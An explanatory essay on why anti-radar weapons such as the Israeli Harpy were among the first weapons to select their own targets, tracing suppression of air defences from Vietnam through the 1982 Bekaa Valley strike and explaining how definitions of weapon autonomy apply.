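# Why weapons that attack air defence radars were among the first to choose their own targets

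## Air defence radars and the meaning of autonomy in a weapon

Anti-radar weapons are missiles and small uncrewed aircraft that find a radar by the radio energy it transmits and then fly into it. Air forces have used them since the 1960s against the radars that direct anti-aircraft missiles. Most attack a particular radar that an aircrew has already found. A person launches the Israeli Harpy, in production by the late 1980s, but nobody picks the radar it attacks. The Harpy flies to an area, circles there for hours if necessary, and dives on a radar whose signal matches its stored list.

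In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, dates the international talks on autonomous weapons to 2014, when the Harpy was already about 25 years old. Armed forces accepted such a weapon against radars long before they accepted one against tanks or people. This is partly because of how an air defence works. The explanation also depends on what "autonomous" means, and people in this field use that word for at least three different things.

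### Why a radar reveals itself

A typical ground-based air defence has four parts. The search radar sweeps a wide volume of sky and detects objects, giving their rough position and heading. The tracking radar holds a narrow beam on one aircraft and measures its position and speed precisely enough to steer a missile. The launcher carries the surface-to-air missiles (SAMs). At the command post, a crew merges the radar reports into tracks, judges which aircraft are hostile and assigns a launcher to each of those. Computers took over some of these tasks early. Work describes the American SAGE network of the late 1950s, which took in reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States, generated the tracks automatically and showed its operators which defences could reach the intruder.

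Some missiles home on heat and need no tracking radar, and some vehicles carry several of the four parts. But most longer-range SAM systems depend on radar to find and track their targets. Without it, even undamaged, loaded launchers may be useless.

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse spreads on the way out, so its strength at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads again on the way back, so its strength at the radar falls with the fourth power. With the same receiving antenna at both ends, the ratio of the echo to the arriving pulse is σ/(4πR²), where R is the distance and σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, an area that measures how strongly it reflects. For a cross-section of 5 square metres at 100 kilometres, the pulse at the aircraft is about 25 billion times stronger than the echo at the radar. A missile's antenna is much smaller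 than a radar's and collects perhaps some thousands of times less energy, but the margin is still enormous. A listener can therefore usually detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the listener, and can follow the signal's direction back to the transmitter.

The crew can switch the radar off, which leaves a weapon that homes on the signal with nothing to follow, but the radar then detects nothing either. A silent radar contributes nothing to air defence until it transmits again, unlike a tank under a camouflage net, which is still a threat to anyone who drives past.

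Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) means destroying, disrupting or silencing ground-based air defences so that aircraft can operate. *Destruction* of enemy air defences refers to the narrower aim of wrecking the equipment permanently. It is often enough to silence a radar temporarily. If fear of attack keeps it off the air for the twenty minutes that a bombing raid needs, the suppression has succeeded, even though the battery could fight again the same evening.

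An anti-radiation missile homes on the radio energy that a radar transmits. A loitering munition is a single-use uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before it attacks. Both carry a seeker, a sensor and processor that detect and follow a target, and the loitering munition's seeker is not necessarily more sophisticated. The two weapons differ mostly in how long they can stay in the air. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, with the Harpy, a loitering munition. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours.

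An aircrew needs a target in mind before firing a HARM, because otherwise the missile will most likely run out of fuel before it finds a radar. The Harpy's operators need only a place where a radar is likely to transmit in the next few hours. The slower Harpy therefore selects the target itself, though its seeker may be no more advanced than the HARM's.

### Three meanings of one word

Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that much of the confusion about autonomous weapons comes from treating three separate ideas as one.

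One aspect of autonomy is the human's role while the machine works. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person before it continues, so a weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts without waiting, but a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the machine has started.

People also use "autonomous" to describe how complex a machine is. In this sense, a tripwire is automatic, a system that follows many programmed rules is automated, and only a machine whose behavior nobody could predict from its code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk, is autonomous. There are no agreed boundaries between these categories.

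The function that the machine performs also matters. A toaster and a landmine both use a simple switch and work with the human out of the loop, but people worry more about the landmine. A self-driving car steers itself, but the passenger still chooses the destination. Scharre and Horowitz therefore thought it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying which function it performs autonomously.

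A weapon's complexity, the function it performs and the human's role in that function can vary independently, as anti-radar weapons show. The Harpy, a propeller-driven aircraft of the 1980s, is not complex by the standards of current AI. It does not learn, and matching a radio signal against a list is an old technique. But it selects its target with the human out of the loop. The label "autonomous" is therefore exact if it describes what the person still decides, though it will seem absurd to someone who takes it to mean intelligent.

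### Did a person choose this target?

The function of a weapon that nearly everyone cares about is target selection. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it, using its sensors and stored rules. So the test for any given attack is whether a person chose the target or only activated the weapon.

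The word "select" is shorthand and can mislead. Scharre and Horowitz worded their definitions so that only people make decisions. They define an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". They thus avoid any claim about what happens inside the machine.

The Harpy's operators choose a target class, meaning the type of object the weapon may attack (here, radars), but that is not the same as choosing a target. The American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a "specific target group" in its glossary as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a particular model of tank. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes,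 ordered the department to update this policy within 90 days.) A draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), takes a similar line: a weapon can count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Some critics of autonomous weapons object that the seeker in every homing missile already selects targets. Scharre and Horowitz answered that, on this reading, autonomous weapons had existed for about seventy years and the whole debate was pointless. They focused instead on how people use the weapon. The American CBU-105, for example, is a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a column of armored vehicles. Each submunition finds a vehicle with its own sensors, and no human assigns vehicles to submunitions. The Department of Defense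 still calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, because a person chose the column and the submunitions reach only an area of roughly 450 by 150 metres.

The answer is reasonable, but it makes the classification depend on what the people who fired the weapon knew as well as on the hardware, and an investigator cannot learn that from the wreckage. An anti-radiation missile is clearly semi-autonomous when the crew fires it at a radar that they have identified and that is transmitting. If they fire it towards a place where they only expect some radar to switch on, the same missile comes close to counting as autonomous, and little besides its flight time of a few minutes keeps it semi-autonomous.

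Cases like this are why some specialists distrust a yes-or-no test. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that autonomy is a spectrum, the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. The two approaches are compatible, because it is usually possible to say whether a person chose the target and, if nobody did, to ask how much discretion the weapon had. That degree of discretion depends on the breadth of the target class, the size of the search area (the bounded zone within which the weapon may look for targets) and the time allowed.

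### Older claims to be first

By this test, two early homing torpedoes that preceded the Harpy were semi-autonomous. Work's history of American weapons starts in May 1943 with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped against German submarines. Underwater microphones around its middle picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered towards it. Scharre and Horowitz begin with a German counterpart, the Zaunkönig or Wren, which ran straight for 400 metres before its listening gear came on. In both cases a crew had found a vessel and fired at it, and the homing only corrected the aim.

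The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 is a much better rival. Crews anchored it in deep water, where its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo, though no person had chosen that submarine as a target. CAPTOR was never officially an autonomous weapon, but only because the American policy excludes mines. Scharre and Horowitz thought mines of this type were arguably closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines. Work judges that the risk of an unintended engagement, an attack on something the commander did not mean to attack, was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields lay. However, CAPTOR waited for a submarine to come within reach instead of travelling in search of one.

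Some defensive systems can also choose their own targets. The US Navy's Aegis, which protects ships against aircraft and missiles, entered service in 1983, and the US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in the same decade. Each has an automatic mode for raids too large or too fast for human operators, in which a computer picks the incoming missiles and fires at them. A person watches and can stop the firing, though perhaps not in time to prevent a particular mistake. These weapons therefore pass the test for autonomy, under supervision. They are also air defences, with the kind of radar that anti-radar weapons attack. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had supervised systems like these in service or in development.

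How common autonomous weapons appear to be depends largely on whether one counts supervised defences. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts the prevailing definition and observes that it includes mundane equipment that has existed for decades. Scharre and Horowitz had warned in 2015 that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, and they treated supervised defences as a notable exception. The disagreement is mainly about whether a system that shoots down missiles to protect its own crew should be considered alongside one sent out to find targets.

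Even among *offensive* weapons that search a wide area, the Harpy had a predecessor, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s. A crew fired it towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If the missile found no ship at the end of its run, it began a radar search of the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship steaming at 55 kilometres an hour for half an hour could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres. Work lists the missile among autonomous weapons, and Scharre and Horowitz class it with the loitering munitions. The Navy never used it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s.

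The anti-ship missile is still a mixed case, because the crew that fired it had a particular ship in mind. The missile searched in order to find that ship again, though it might find a different one. The Harpy's operators, by contrast, need not have a particular radar in mind. When Scharre and Horowitz looked in 2015 for loitering munitions in service that selected their own targets, the Harpy was the only one they could find.

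## 1965 to 1982: radar crews against radar-homing missiles

The Harpy developed out of a contest between aircrews and radar crews that began over North Vietnam in 1965. The United States first responded to radar-guided missiles by sending aircrews to look for the radars, and uncrewed aircraft gradually took over parts of that job.

### Bait and homing missiles over North Vietnam

On 24 July 1965 a missile battery near Hanoi shot down an American F-4 fighter-bomber, the first aircraft the United States lost to a surface-to-air missile in the Vietnam War. The battery fired the Soviet-made missile that NATO called the SA-2. One tracking radar served all of the battery's launchers, of which there were about six. It followed both the aircraft and the outgoing missile, while equipment beside it calculated steering commands and sent them to the missile by radio. If the crew switched the radar off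 while a missile was in the air, the missile flew on unguided and almost certainly missed.

SA-2 batteries were hard to find because their crews could pack up and drive from one prepared firing site to another. *Bolts from Orion* (Brown, 2019), a paper from the US Air Force's staff college, repeats an estimate that the North Vietnamese rotated 50 batteries among 150 sites. If that is right, two sites in three were empty at any moment, and a photograph taken two days before a bombing raid was a poor guide to where the missiles were. A radar signal was much better evidence that a site was occupied, because an empty site did not transmit.

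The US Air Force formed special crews, code-named Wild Weasel, to find missile sites by their radar signals and attack them. They flew two-seat jets, at first the F-100 and later the F-105, with receivers that detected a radar and showed its direction. One crew member flew while the other watched the receivers. They went in ahead of the bombers as bait, letting the missile battery's radar track them so that they could follow its signal until they saw the site, which they attacked with rockets, guns and bombs. The first of these aircraft reached Thailand in November 1965. In December the North Vietnamese shot one down, and two days later another crew used this method to destroy a missile site.

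From 1966 the crews also carried the Shrike, an anti-radiation missile that the US Navy had developed. It could hit a radar that the crew had not seen, but only if the radar used the frequency band of the seeker that technicians had fitted before take-off. Its range was shorter than the SA-2's, so the aircraft still had to come within reach of the battery. The missile also steered only by the signal it was receiving at that moment.

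Radar crews quickly learned to exploit the Shrike's dependence on their signal. When they saw an aircraft pull up and release something, they switched off the radar or swung its antenna away, leaving the missile with nothing to follow. They also learned to transmit less. Search radars farther back tracked the raid, and the battery turned on its own radar only for the last part of the engagement. But a crew that switched off in the middle of an engagement wasted the missile it had just fired, and a crew that transmitted briefly had less time to aim.

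The next American missile, the Standard ARM of 1968, had a longer range than the Shrike and a seeker that covered more kinds of radar. It also had a memory, so it could keep flying towards the radar's last known position after the signal stopped. Engineers built it from a naval anti-aircraft missile, and it was large, heavy and expensive. The memory helps less the earlier the radar crew switches off. If the stored direction is wrong by one degree, a missile with 10 kilometres still to fly will land about 175 metres from the radar, probably too far away to wreck it. With one kilometre to fly, it will miss by about 17 metres.

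The other remedy was a faster missile. If a missile averaging 500 metres a second is launched from 30 kilometres away, and the radar crew takes 20 seconds to notice it and switch off, the missile must fly the last 20 kilometres using the radar's stored position. At twice the speed, that distance falls to 10 kilometres. American engineers began work on the HARM, short for High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, in the early 1970s for this reason. It entered service in the mid-1980s, too late to be used in Vietnam.

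### What a threat is worth

A Shrike that missed because the crew had switched off their radar still suppressed it if the bombers were overhead at the time. American doctrine came to treat such temporary suppression as a result in its own right, and the official definition of SEAD that Brown quotes includes activity that "temporarily degrades" air defences.

Some aircrews fired missiles mainly to keep radars switched off. Brown describes the "preemptive shot", in which an aircraft launches an anti-radiation missile over a suspected site before the radar there comes on. The missile can attack as soon as the radar starts to transmit, so the radar crew may leave the radar off if they know or suspect that a missile is on the way. The bombers get past whether the radar is attacked or stays off.

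A missile threatens a radar crew only until it comes down. Even with the HARM, which can stay in the air for four and a half minutes, an air force would have to send five missiles one after another towards every radar on the route to cover a twenty-minute raid, and the radar crews could switch on again as soon as the last one hit the ground. An aircraft that still has missiles under its wings is a longer-lasting threat, but it has to stay within range of the battery, which puts the people on board at risk. It also runs short of fuel, so a radar crew can wait for it to leave.

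The Americans were already flying unarmed drones where they did not want to risk pilots. Brown counts 3,435 reconnaissance missions by uncrewed aircraft during the Vietnam War, many of them over heavy air defences. The main type was the Ryan 147 Lightning Bug, a small jet that a transport aircraft carried under its wing and released. Israel adapted the Lightning Bug to help find Egyptian missile sites in 1973.

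### Israel's losses in 1973

Israel had been fighting Soviet-made missiles since the War of Attrition of 1969–70 along the Suez Canal. Egypt used the ceasefire of August 1970 to start building a dense belt of air defences beside the canal. By October 1973 it had 70 SA-2 systems, 65 of the newer SA-3, 20 of the SA-6, and perhaps 3,000 shoulder-fired SA-7 missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). Syria had another 34 missile batteries. The SA-6 was the important new system because its radar and launchers travelled on tracked vehicles and could leave a position soon after firing.

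The Israeli Air Force had planned to destroy the missile sites in waves of attacks timed to the second. *Airpower in 20th Century* explains that the plan assumed the air force would have time to do this at the start of a war, before it turned to supporting the army. But Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise on 6 October 1973, and the army needed help immediately, so Israeli pilots had to fly into defences that nobody had suppressed.

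In the first three days Israel lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), a loss rate of roughly 4 percent per sortie. At that rate, a pilot has an even chance of losing an aircraft within 17 sorties. Army Aviation Magazine's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* gave an official American estimate of 105 aircraft and two helicopters lost in the whole war and attributed about 90 percent of the aircraft losses to anti-aircraft fire.

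That 90 percent includes losses to guns and to the SA-7, a heat-seeking missile with no radar to attack, so even a perfect weapon against radars would have saved only some of the aircraft. The magazine considered the SA-6 the most potent of the air defence weapons and credited the older SA-2 and SA-3 with few kills.

The losses were also less extraordinary than they seemed at the time. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967, when the Arab states had only rudimentary air defences. Army Aviation Magazine put the 1973 losses at twice those of 1967, but Israel flew far more sorties in 1973. If it lost 105 aircraft in 1973 and half that number in the roughly 3,300 sorties of 1967, the 1967 rate was about one loss per 63 sorties. The rate over the whole 1973 war was about one per 100, and the 4 percent figure applies only to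 the first three days.

The CIA analysts thought the missiles' main effect was to disrupt Israeli attacks, rather than to shoot down or damage aircraft. On the Golan Heights, the Israeli air force tried so hard to avoid the Syrian defences that Israeli ground troops hardly saw it. When it did take risks there, the Syrians hit its aircraft at two to three times the rate the Egyptians did. The missiles suppressed even undamaged aircraft by keeping them away from the battle, just as the Wild Weasels had suppressed undamaged North Vietnamese radars by making their crews keep them switched off.

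David Ivry, the air force's second in command during the war, concluded from it that "we have to find an answer to the SAM batteries."

### The Bekaa Valley, 9 June 1982

In April 1981 Syria began to move missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, and within days its troops were advancing into areas where those batteries could reach the aircraft supporting them. In *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (1983), Clarke and nine other officers at the US National War College counted 19 missile sites, with a little over 200 missiles ready to fire and 450 to 500 anti-aircraft guns around them. Most of the missiles were SA-6s.

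Israel had been preparing for a long time, and the Syrians had made it easier. In *The Bekaa Valley*, a US Air Force case study, Clary (1988) faults the crews of a mobile missile system for leaving it dug in at the same places for over a year. He also faults them for switching on their radars often and using more of them than their practice engagements required. Small Israeli drones flew over the valley throughout. The Mastiff carried a television camera, and one version of the Scout recorded radar signals. Sanders (2002) describes in *UAVs* how the Israelis then programmed the frequencies into their anti-radiation missiles. Aircrews rehearsed against dummy sites in the Negev desert.

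Some of the batteries were less static than Clary implies. Ivry, who by then commanded the air force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the original plan covered 14 sites. On 8 June drones spotted five more SA-6 batteries moving in from the Golan Heights, and Ivry changed the plan the next morning to include them.

The attack began that afternoon, at two o'clock according to Ivry and at three according to Clarke. First, a large force of decoy drones, some of them gliders and some powered, approached from the south and west. On radar they looked like attacking aircraft. Because the sun was behind them, the Syrians could not easily follow them through optical sights and had to rely on radar, and to leave it on for longer.

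The Syrian crews fired most of their ready missiles at the decoys. While they were reloading, a squadron of F-4s came in fast and low behind the hills and launched anti-radiation missiles at the radars. At the same time the Israelis jammed the radar frequencies, filled the air with chaff (strips that reflect radar) and shelled the sites, using the drones' television pictures to correct their aim. Between 60 and 80 more aircraft followed with bombs. Some Syrian crews went on firing without radar guidance, but their missiles were unlikely to hit manoeuvring aircraft.

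Clary says the anti-radiation missiles were the Shrike and the Standard, the two that American crews had used over Vietnam. North Vietnamese crews had beaten the Shrike by switching off their radars. The Syrians could have done the same, but they believed that a large raid was coming straight at them, and a crew in that position has to keep its radar on. The decoys therefore used up Syrian missiles and also countered the Shrike's main weakness, by giving the radar crews a strong reason to keep transmitting.

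Some radars survived the first strikes, and according to Clarke the Syrians returned to the old countermeasure of leaving them switched off. This saved the equipment but left the valley undefended against the bombers.

Sources still disagree on how many of the 19 batteries Israel destroyed. Ivry said it destroyed all of them within two hours. Sanders also gives 19, but calls them "neutralized". Clary gives 17, in an attack lasting ten minutes. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19*, which takes its title from the Israeli name for the attack, gives 15 in two hours. Clarke gives 16 to 19 and calls them disabled. Some of the disagreement may be over wording, because a battery with a burnt-out radar and intact launchers is disabled but not destroyed, and the ten minutes may refer only to the opening strikes. Ivry was in the best position to know, but also had the most reason to be proud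 of the result. The details remain classified. Ivry and Clary agree that Israel lost no aircraft in the attack on the batteries. Syria sent up fighters to interfere, and lost more than 80 fighters over the next few days.

Israel's success in 1982 depended on more than anti-radiation missiles, so it does not prove that the missiles had beaten the radar crews. Clarke notes that the plan needed drones, jammers, artillery and aircraft to be precisely timed and fully effective. Clary points out that the batteries were mostly in fixed positions that the Israelis already knew, and that Israel held the initiative throughout. The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) is more cautious still, remarking that minor wars do not normally yield major lessons and that some of the Israeli tactics would not suit open warfare on the Golan Heights.

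### The batteries that moved

A smaller episode two weeks later was probably a better guide to what came next. Syria moved more missiles into Lebanon, and a missile fired from inside Syria shot down an F-4 circling in the area. Ivry ordered an immediate strike and believed it hit three of the four batteries. He called it "much more a kind of hunting". This time the Israelis did not have a year of photographs to work from. Drones followed the vehicles, but the crews drove into villages, and the aircraft had to wait for them to come out.

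People still chose every target in this hunt, as they had on 9 June, so the weapons were semi-autonomous in Work's sense. Drones could watch for hours but could not attack, and an anti-radiation missile stayed in the air for only a few minutes, so an armed aircraft had to stay close enough to fire when a drone found a target. In June 1982 the Syrians shot down the aircraft doing this. Israel had only one squadron of drones, which Ivry considered too few, although it was enough to keep at least two in the air at all times.

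In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) write that Israel developed the Harpy on the basis of its success with anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones in the 1982 war. Their evidence for this connection is thin, because the article they cite on the war, the one by Sanders, does not mention the Harpy. Still, the explanation is likely, because the timing fits and the Harpy combines a drone's ability to stay in the air with a missile's ability to home on a radar, which Israel had previously used in separate machines.

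To keep 19 batteries silent for one hour by threat alone, an air force using missiles that fly for four and a half minutes would need to fire 14 in succession at each battery, or 266 altogether. If the radar crews stayed off the air, none of the missiles would hit anything. A single radar-homing weapon that could circle for two or three hours could threaten a battery for the whole hour. It would have to be uncrewed, because it would spend its flight within range of the batteries' missiles, and cheap, because many such weapons would run out of fuel over radars that never switched on.

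## The Harpy from 1989: how it searches for and chooses a radar

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI, then called Israel Aircraft Industries), first flew in 1989, seven years after the attack in the Bekaa Valley. Company officials explain in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* that IAI already had missiles that needed no guidance after launch, but operators were not always certain where their targets were. The Harpy was IAI's first solution to that problem because it could wait in the air until a radar transmitted.

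### Where the design came from

IAI says it developed the Harpy itself by combining its missile technology with drone designs. Other accounts partly credit South Africa or West Germany, and the dates they give are hard to reconcile.

The South African candidate is the ARD-10 Lark, a drone from Kentron. Bayou Renaissance Man's *The early days of drone warfare* (2026), a blog post by someone peripherally involved in the electronics of South African drones, traces it to the war in Angola in 1987–88. South African forces used Seeker reconnaissance drones to draw fire from Soviet-made missile batteries, which they then shelled with long-range guns. One Seeker reportedly survived 16 or 17 missiles before the Angolan side shot it down. Kentron developed the ARD-10 to provoke air defences in the same way, but South Africa cancelled the project as the war ended, and Israel bought the design cheaply.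 If this is right, Kentron designed and sold the drone, and IAI turned it into a weapon and flew it, all within about two years.

The West German candidate is an anti-radar drone from the aircraft company Dornier. Wikipedia's *Dornier DAR* says the project ended partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and that Israel then bought details of the design. The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, so that sale cannot explain a weapon that flew in 1989. Defense Update's *Loitering Weapons are making a Comeback* (2009) gives an account that fits the dates, in which Israel and West Germany worked together on a radar-hunting drone in the early 1980s, the Germans turned to an unarmed reconnaissance drone instead, and Israel went on to finish the Harpy.

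None of these accounts rests on published contracts or design papers. Even if both foreign designs reached Israel, they probably contributed little more than an airframe. According to Wikipedia, Dornier's project never produced a workable seeker, and the blog describes the ARD-10 as a reconnaissance drone that provoked radars rather than attacking them. The Harpy needs its seeker and its list of signals to select a target, and by 1982 Israel had already been recording Syrian radar signals and programming them into missiles. Flight International, a British aviation magazine, reported in 2005 that the Harpy contained no subsystems made in the United States. This evidence best fits an Israeli programme with some outside help on the aircraft.

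IAI's own dates are also imprecise. Its October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, claims over 40 years of operational experience, which would put the weapon in service by 1985, four years before its first test. The 40 years probably run from the start of development. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* credits IAI with inventing the loitering munition, which overlooks the earlier Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. IAI's product page makes the narrower and safer claim that the Harpy was the first *anti-radiation* loitering munition.

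### Range, endurance and warhead

Published figures for the Harpy vary, partly because IAI has upgraded it several times. Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes a version that weighs 135 kilograms, is 2.1 metres long and has a wingspan of 2.7 metres. Flight International reported that the 2005 version had a 32-kilogram warhead.

IAI unveiled the Harpy NG, for "New Generation", at an air show in Singapore in February 2016. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, reported that it weighed 160 kilograms, carried 15 kilograms of explosives, flew at an average of 120 kilometres an hour and could stay up for about nine hours, 40 percent longer than the previous model. Ynetnews gave the same explosive weight for earlier models, and the 32-kilogram figure may include the casing, so the warhead had not necessarily shrunk.

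If nine hours was an increase of 40 percent, the previous model could fly for about six and a half hours. Scharre and Horowitz calculated their much lower figure of at least 2.7 hours by dividing the maximum range by the top speed, but a slower flight over the same distance lasts longer. The previous model also may not have been the original, since Flight International had reported an earlier upgrade that increased range and loitering time.

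The ranges are harder to reconcile. Scharre and Horowitz give 500 kilometres, whereas Vayu Aerospace reports that upgrades extended the range to 200. The larger figure is probably the length of the whole flight path, and the smaller one the maximum distance from the launcher to the search area. A Harpy NG that flies for nine hours at 120 kilometres an hour covers 1,080 kilometres. If its search area is 200 kilometres away, it arrives after an hour and forty minutes and has more than seven hours left to search. On these numbers, four weapons launched one after another could threaten the radars in one area for a whole day.

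### One mission, from planning to impact

People make all their decisions before the launch. Operators at a ground control station plot a route of waypoints, which also defines the search area. The weapon carries an emitter library, a stored list of the signal characteristics of the radars it is permitted to attack. Intelligence staff have to compile such a list, normally from recordings of the other side's radars. Just before launch, the crew test the seeker with a device that imitates a radar.

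Each Harpy has its own program. Defense Update describes a battery of three trucks, each with 18 launchers, that can launch 54 Harpys in a coordinated attack without their getting in one another's way.

A rocket pushes the weapon out of its canister, the wings unfold, and a small piston engine starts to drive a propeller at the back. The Harpy then flies to the search area by itself and circles there, at up to 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article that IAI helped to prepare. Flight International mentioned a radio link to the ground in 2005 only as a feature of a planned version, so the Harpys then in service presumably had none. Once they were in the air, nobody could redirect them or call them back. (IAI's later Harop does have a link, and an operator controls its attack.)

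While the Harpy circles, its seeker receives radio signals from along and across the flight path. The seeker transmits nothing, so it gives the radar crew no signal that could warn them.

When the seeker picks up a signal, the processor compares it with the emitter library. The weapon selects its target at this step. If the signal matches no entry, the weapon keeps circling. Short descriptions tend to leave out the comparison. Flight International, for example, wrote that the Harpy circles until its sensor "detects an electromagnetic emission" and then dives. Taken literally, this wording would also cover signals from a mobile phone mast.

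Several signals may match at once, so the weapon needs a rule for choosing between them. Defense Update mentions that the Harpy "prioritizes the threat", but IAI has not published how. A simple rule would be a fixed ranking, which might place tracking radars above search radars and use signal strength to break ties. The rules must also settle whether to attack a minor search radar if it is the only listed radar transmitting, or wait for a more important one. People have to make that choice in advance, without knowing which radars will be transmitting.

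The Harpy homes on the radar's signal and attacks in a near-vertical dive. The Aviationist notes that most air defences have a blind spot directly above them. The warhead explodes just over the radar to maximise damage to the antenna and the equipment around it. At 225 knots, the top speed given in The Aviationist's article, a dive from 4,600 metres takes about 40 seconds.

The radar crew may switch off the radar during those 40 seconds. If the signal stops, the Harpy breaks off the dive and goes back to circling, whereas the Standard ARM flew on towards the radar's last known position. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes this as automatic, so no operator has to order it. A fast missile gets only one pass, so even an old position is better than none, but a Harpy with hours of fuel left can wait for the radar to come on again. The Harpy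 presumably cannot pull out of its dive below a certain height, but IAI does not publish that figure.

Defense Update describes a Harpy that destroys itself over a designated area if no listed radar transmits before the mission ends. Ynetnews reported that operators of the Harpy NG can also program a secondary target in case the primary one is missing, or have the weapon crash in a place they choose. The Harpy cannot land, so each launch uses up a weapon even if the enemy's radars stay off. The Aviationist explains that landing gear or a parachute would have made it heavier and more expensive, and that IAI fitted simple landing gear only to prototypes.

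### How a seeker matches a signal

IAI does not publish exactly what the seeker measures. Watts and Bode mention only "prespecified radio frequencies", while The Aviationist refers to a radar's "signature". In textbook accounts of electronic warfare, a signature includes at least three measurements: the number of radio waves per second (frequency), how long each burst of energy lasts (pulse length), and the time from the start of one burst to the start of the next (pulse spacing).

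These values help to identify a radar because they depend on its job. To measure distance without confusion, a simple radar has to receive the echo of one pulse before it sends the next. It can do this only up to a distance of cT/2, where c is the speed of light and T is the pulse spacing. A spacing of one thousandth of a second gives 150 kilometres. The pulse length affects how well the radar can separate two aircraft. A pulse that lasts one millionth of a second is 300 metres long, and in a simple radar the echoes of two aircraft merge if one is less than 150 metres farther away than the other. A radar that searches at long distances therefore tends to have a different signal from one that tracks a single aircraft. But two radars that do similar jobs can have similar signals, even if one belongs to an army and the other to an airport.

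Suppose an emitter library has one entry, for a hostile tracking radar, and a signal matches it only if all three measurements fall within the permitted ranges. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Frequency | Pulse length | Pulse spacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library entry | 60–64 | 9–11 | 480–520 | |
| Signal A, the hostile radar | 62 | 10 | 505 | Match |
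| Signal B, a weather radar | 63 | 10 | 850 | Rejection |
| Signal C, a harbour radar | 61 | 11 | 490 | False match |

The weapon dives on the hostile radar. It ignores the weather radar, which has the right frequency and pulse length but leaves too much time between pulses. It also dives on the harbour radar, which helps ships avoid each other, because all three of its values are in range. The processor has applied its rule correctly, but the rule does not distinguish the harbour radar from the hostile one.

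One remedy is to make the ranges narrower. If the library allowed only spacings from 495 to 520, it would exclude the harbour radar. It would also exclude the hostile radar if its crew changed the spacing to 485, and many radars can vary their signals. Narrower ranges therefore reduce attacks on the wrong radar but increase failures to attack the right one. The people who prepare the library have to choose the ranges before the launch, using whatever recordings they have.

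Radars with similar jobs tend to be alike in several ways at once, so the three measurements are not independent, and this makes false matches more common. Suppose that each permitted range covers a tenth of the signals in use and that an area contains 50 radars that are not targets. If the measurements were independent, only one of these radars in 1,000 would match on all three, and the chance of any false match in the area would be about 5 percent. If half of the radars that match on frequency also match on the other two measurements, the rate is one in 20, and the area contains two or three false matches on average.

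Measurements are less reliable in crowded surroundings because the pulses of many radars arrive mixed together, and the processor has to sort out which belong to the same radar before it can measure the spacing between pulses. Boulanin and Verbruggen, in a study published by SIPRI, reported more generally that the performance of autonomous targeting technology falls rapidly as the surroundings become more cluttered.

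Even a correct match identifies only the type of radar. If both sides in a war have bought the same model, the three measurements may not show whose it is.

### What the extra hours change

The HARM also homes passively on radar emissions, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-88 HARM* (2022). The important differences are how long each weapon can search and how large an area it can cover. By Scharre and Horowitz's figures, the Harpy can stay in the air 36 times as long as the HARM.

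A simple model shows how much time in the air matters. Suppose that once an hour on average, at unpredictable times, a radar crew transmit for long enough to be attacked. The chance that they do so at least once in t hours is 1 − e^(−t). That chance is about 7 percent during the flight of a HARM, even if the missile could attack at any moment of it. It is 86 percent for a Harpy that circles for two hours and 99.9 percent for one that circles for seven. The Harpy's operators can therefore reasonably expect to hit something even if they have no particular radar in mind.

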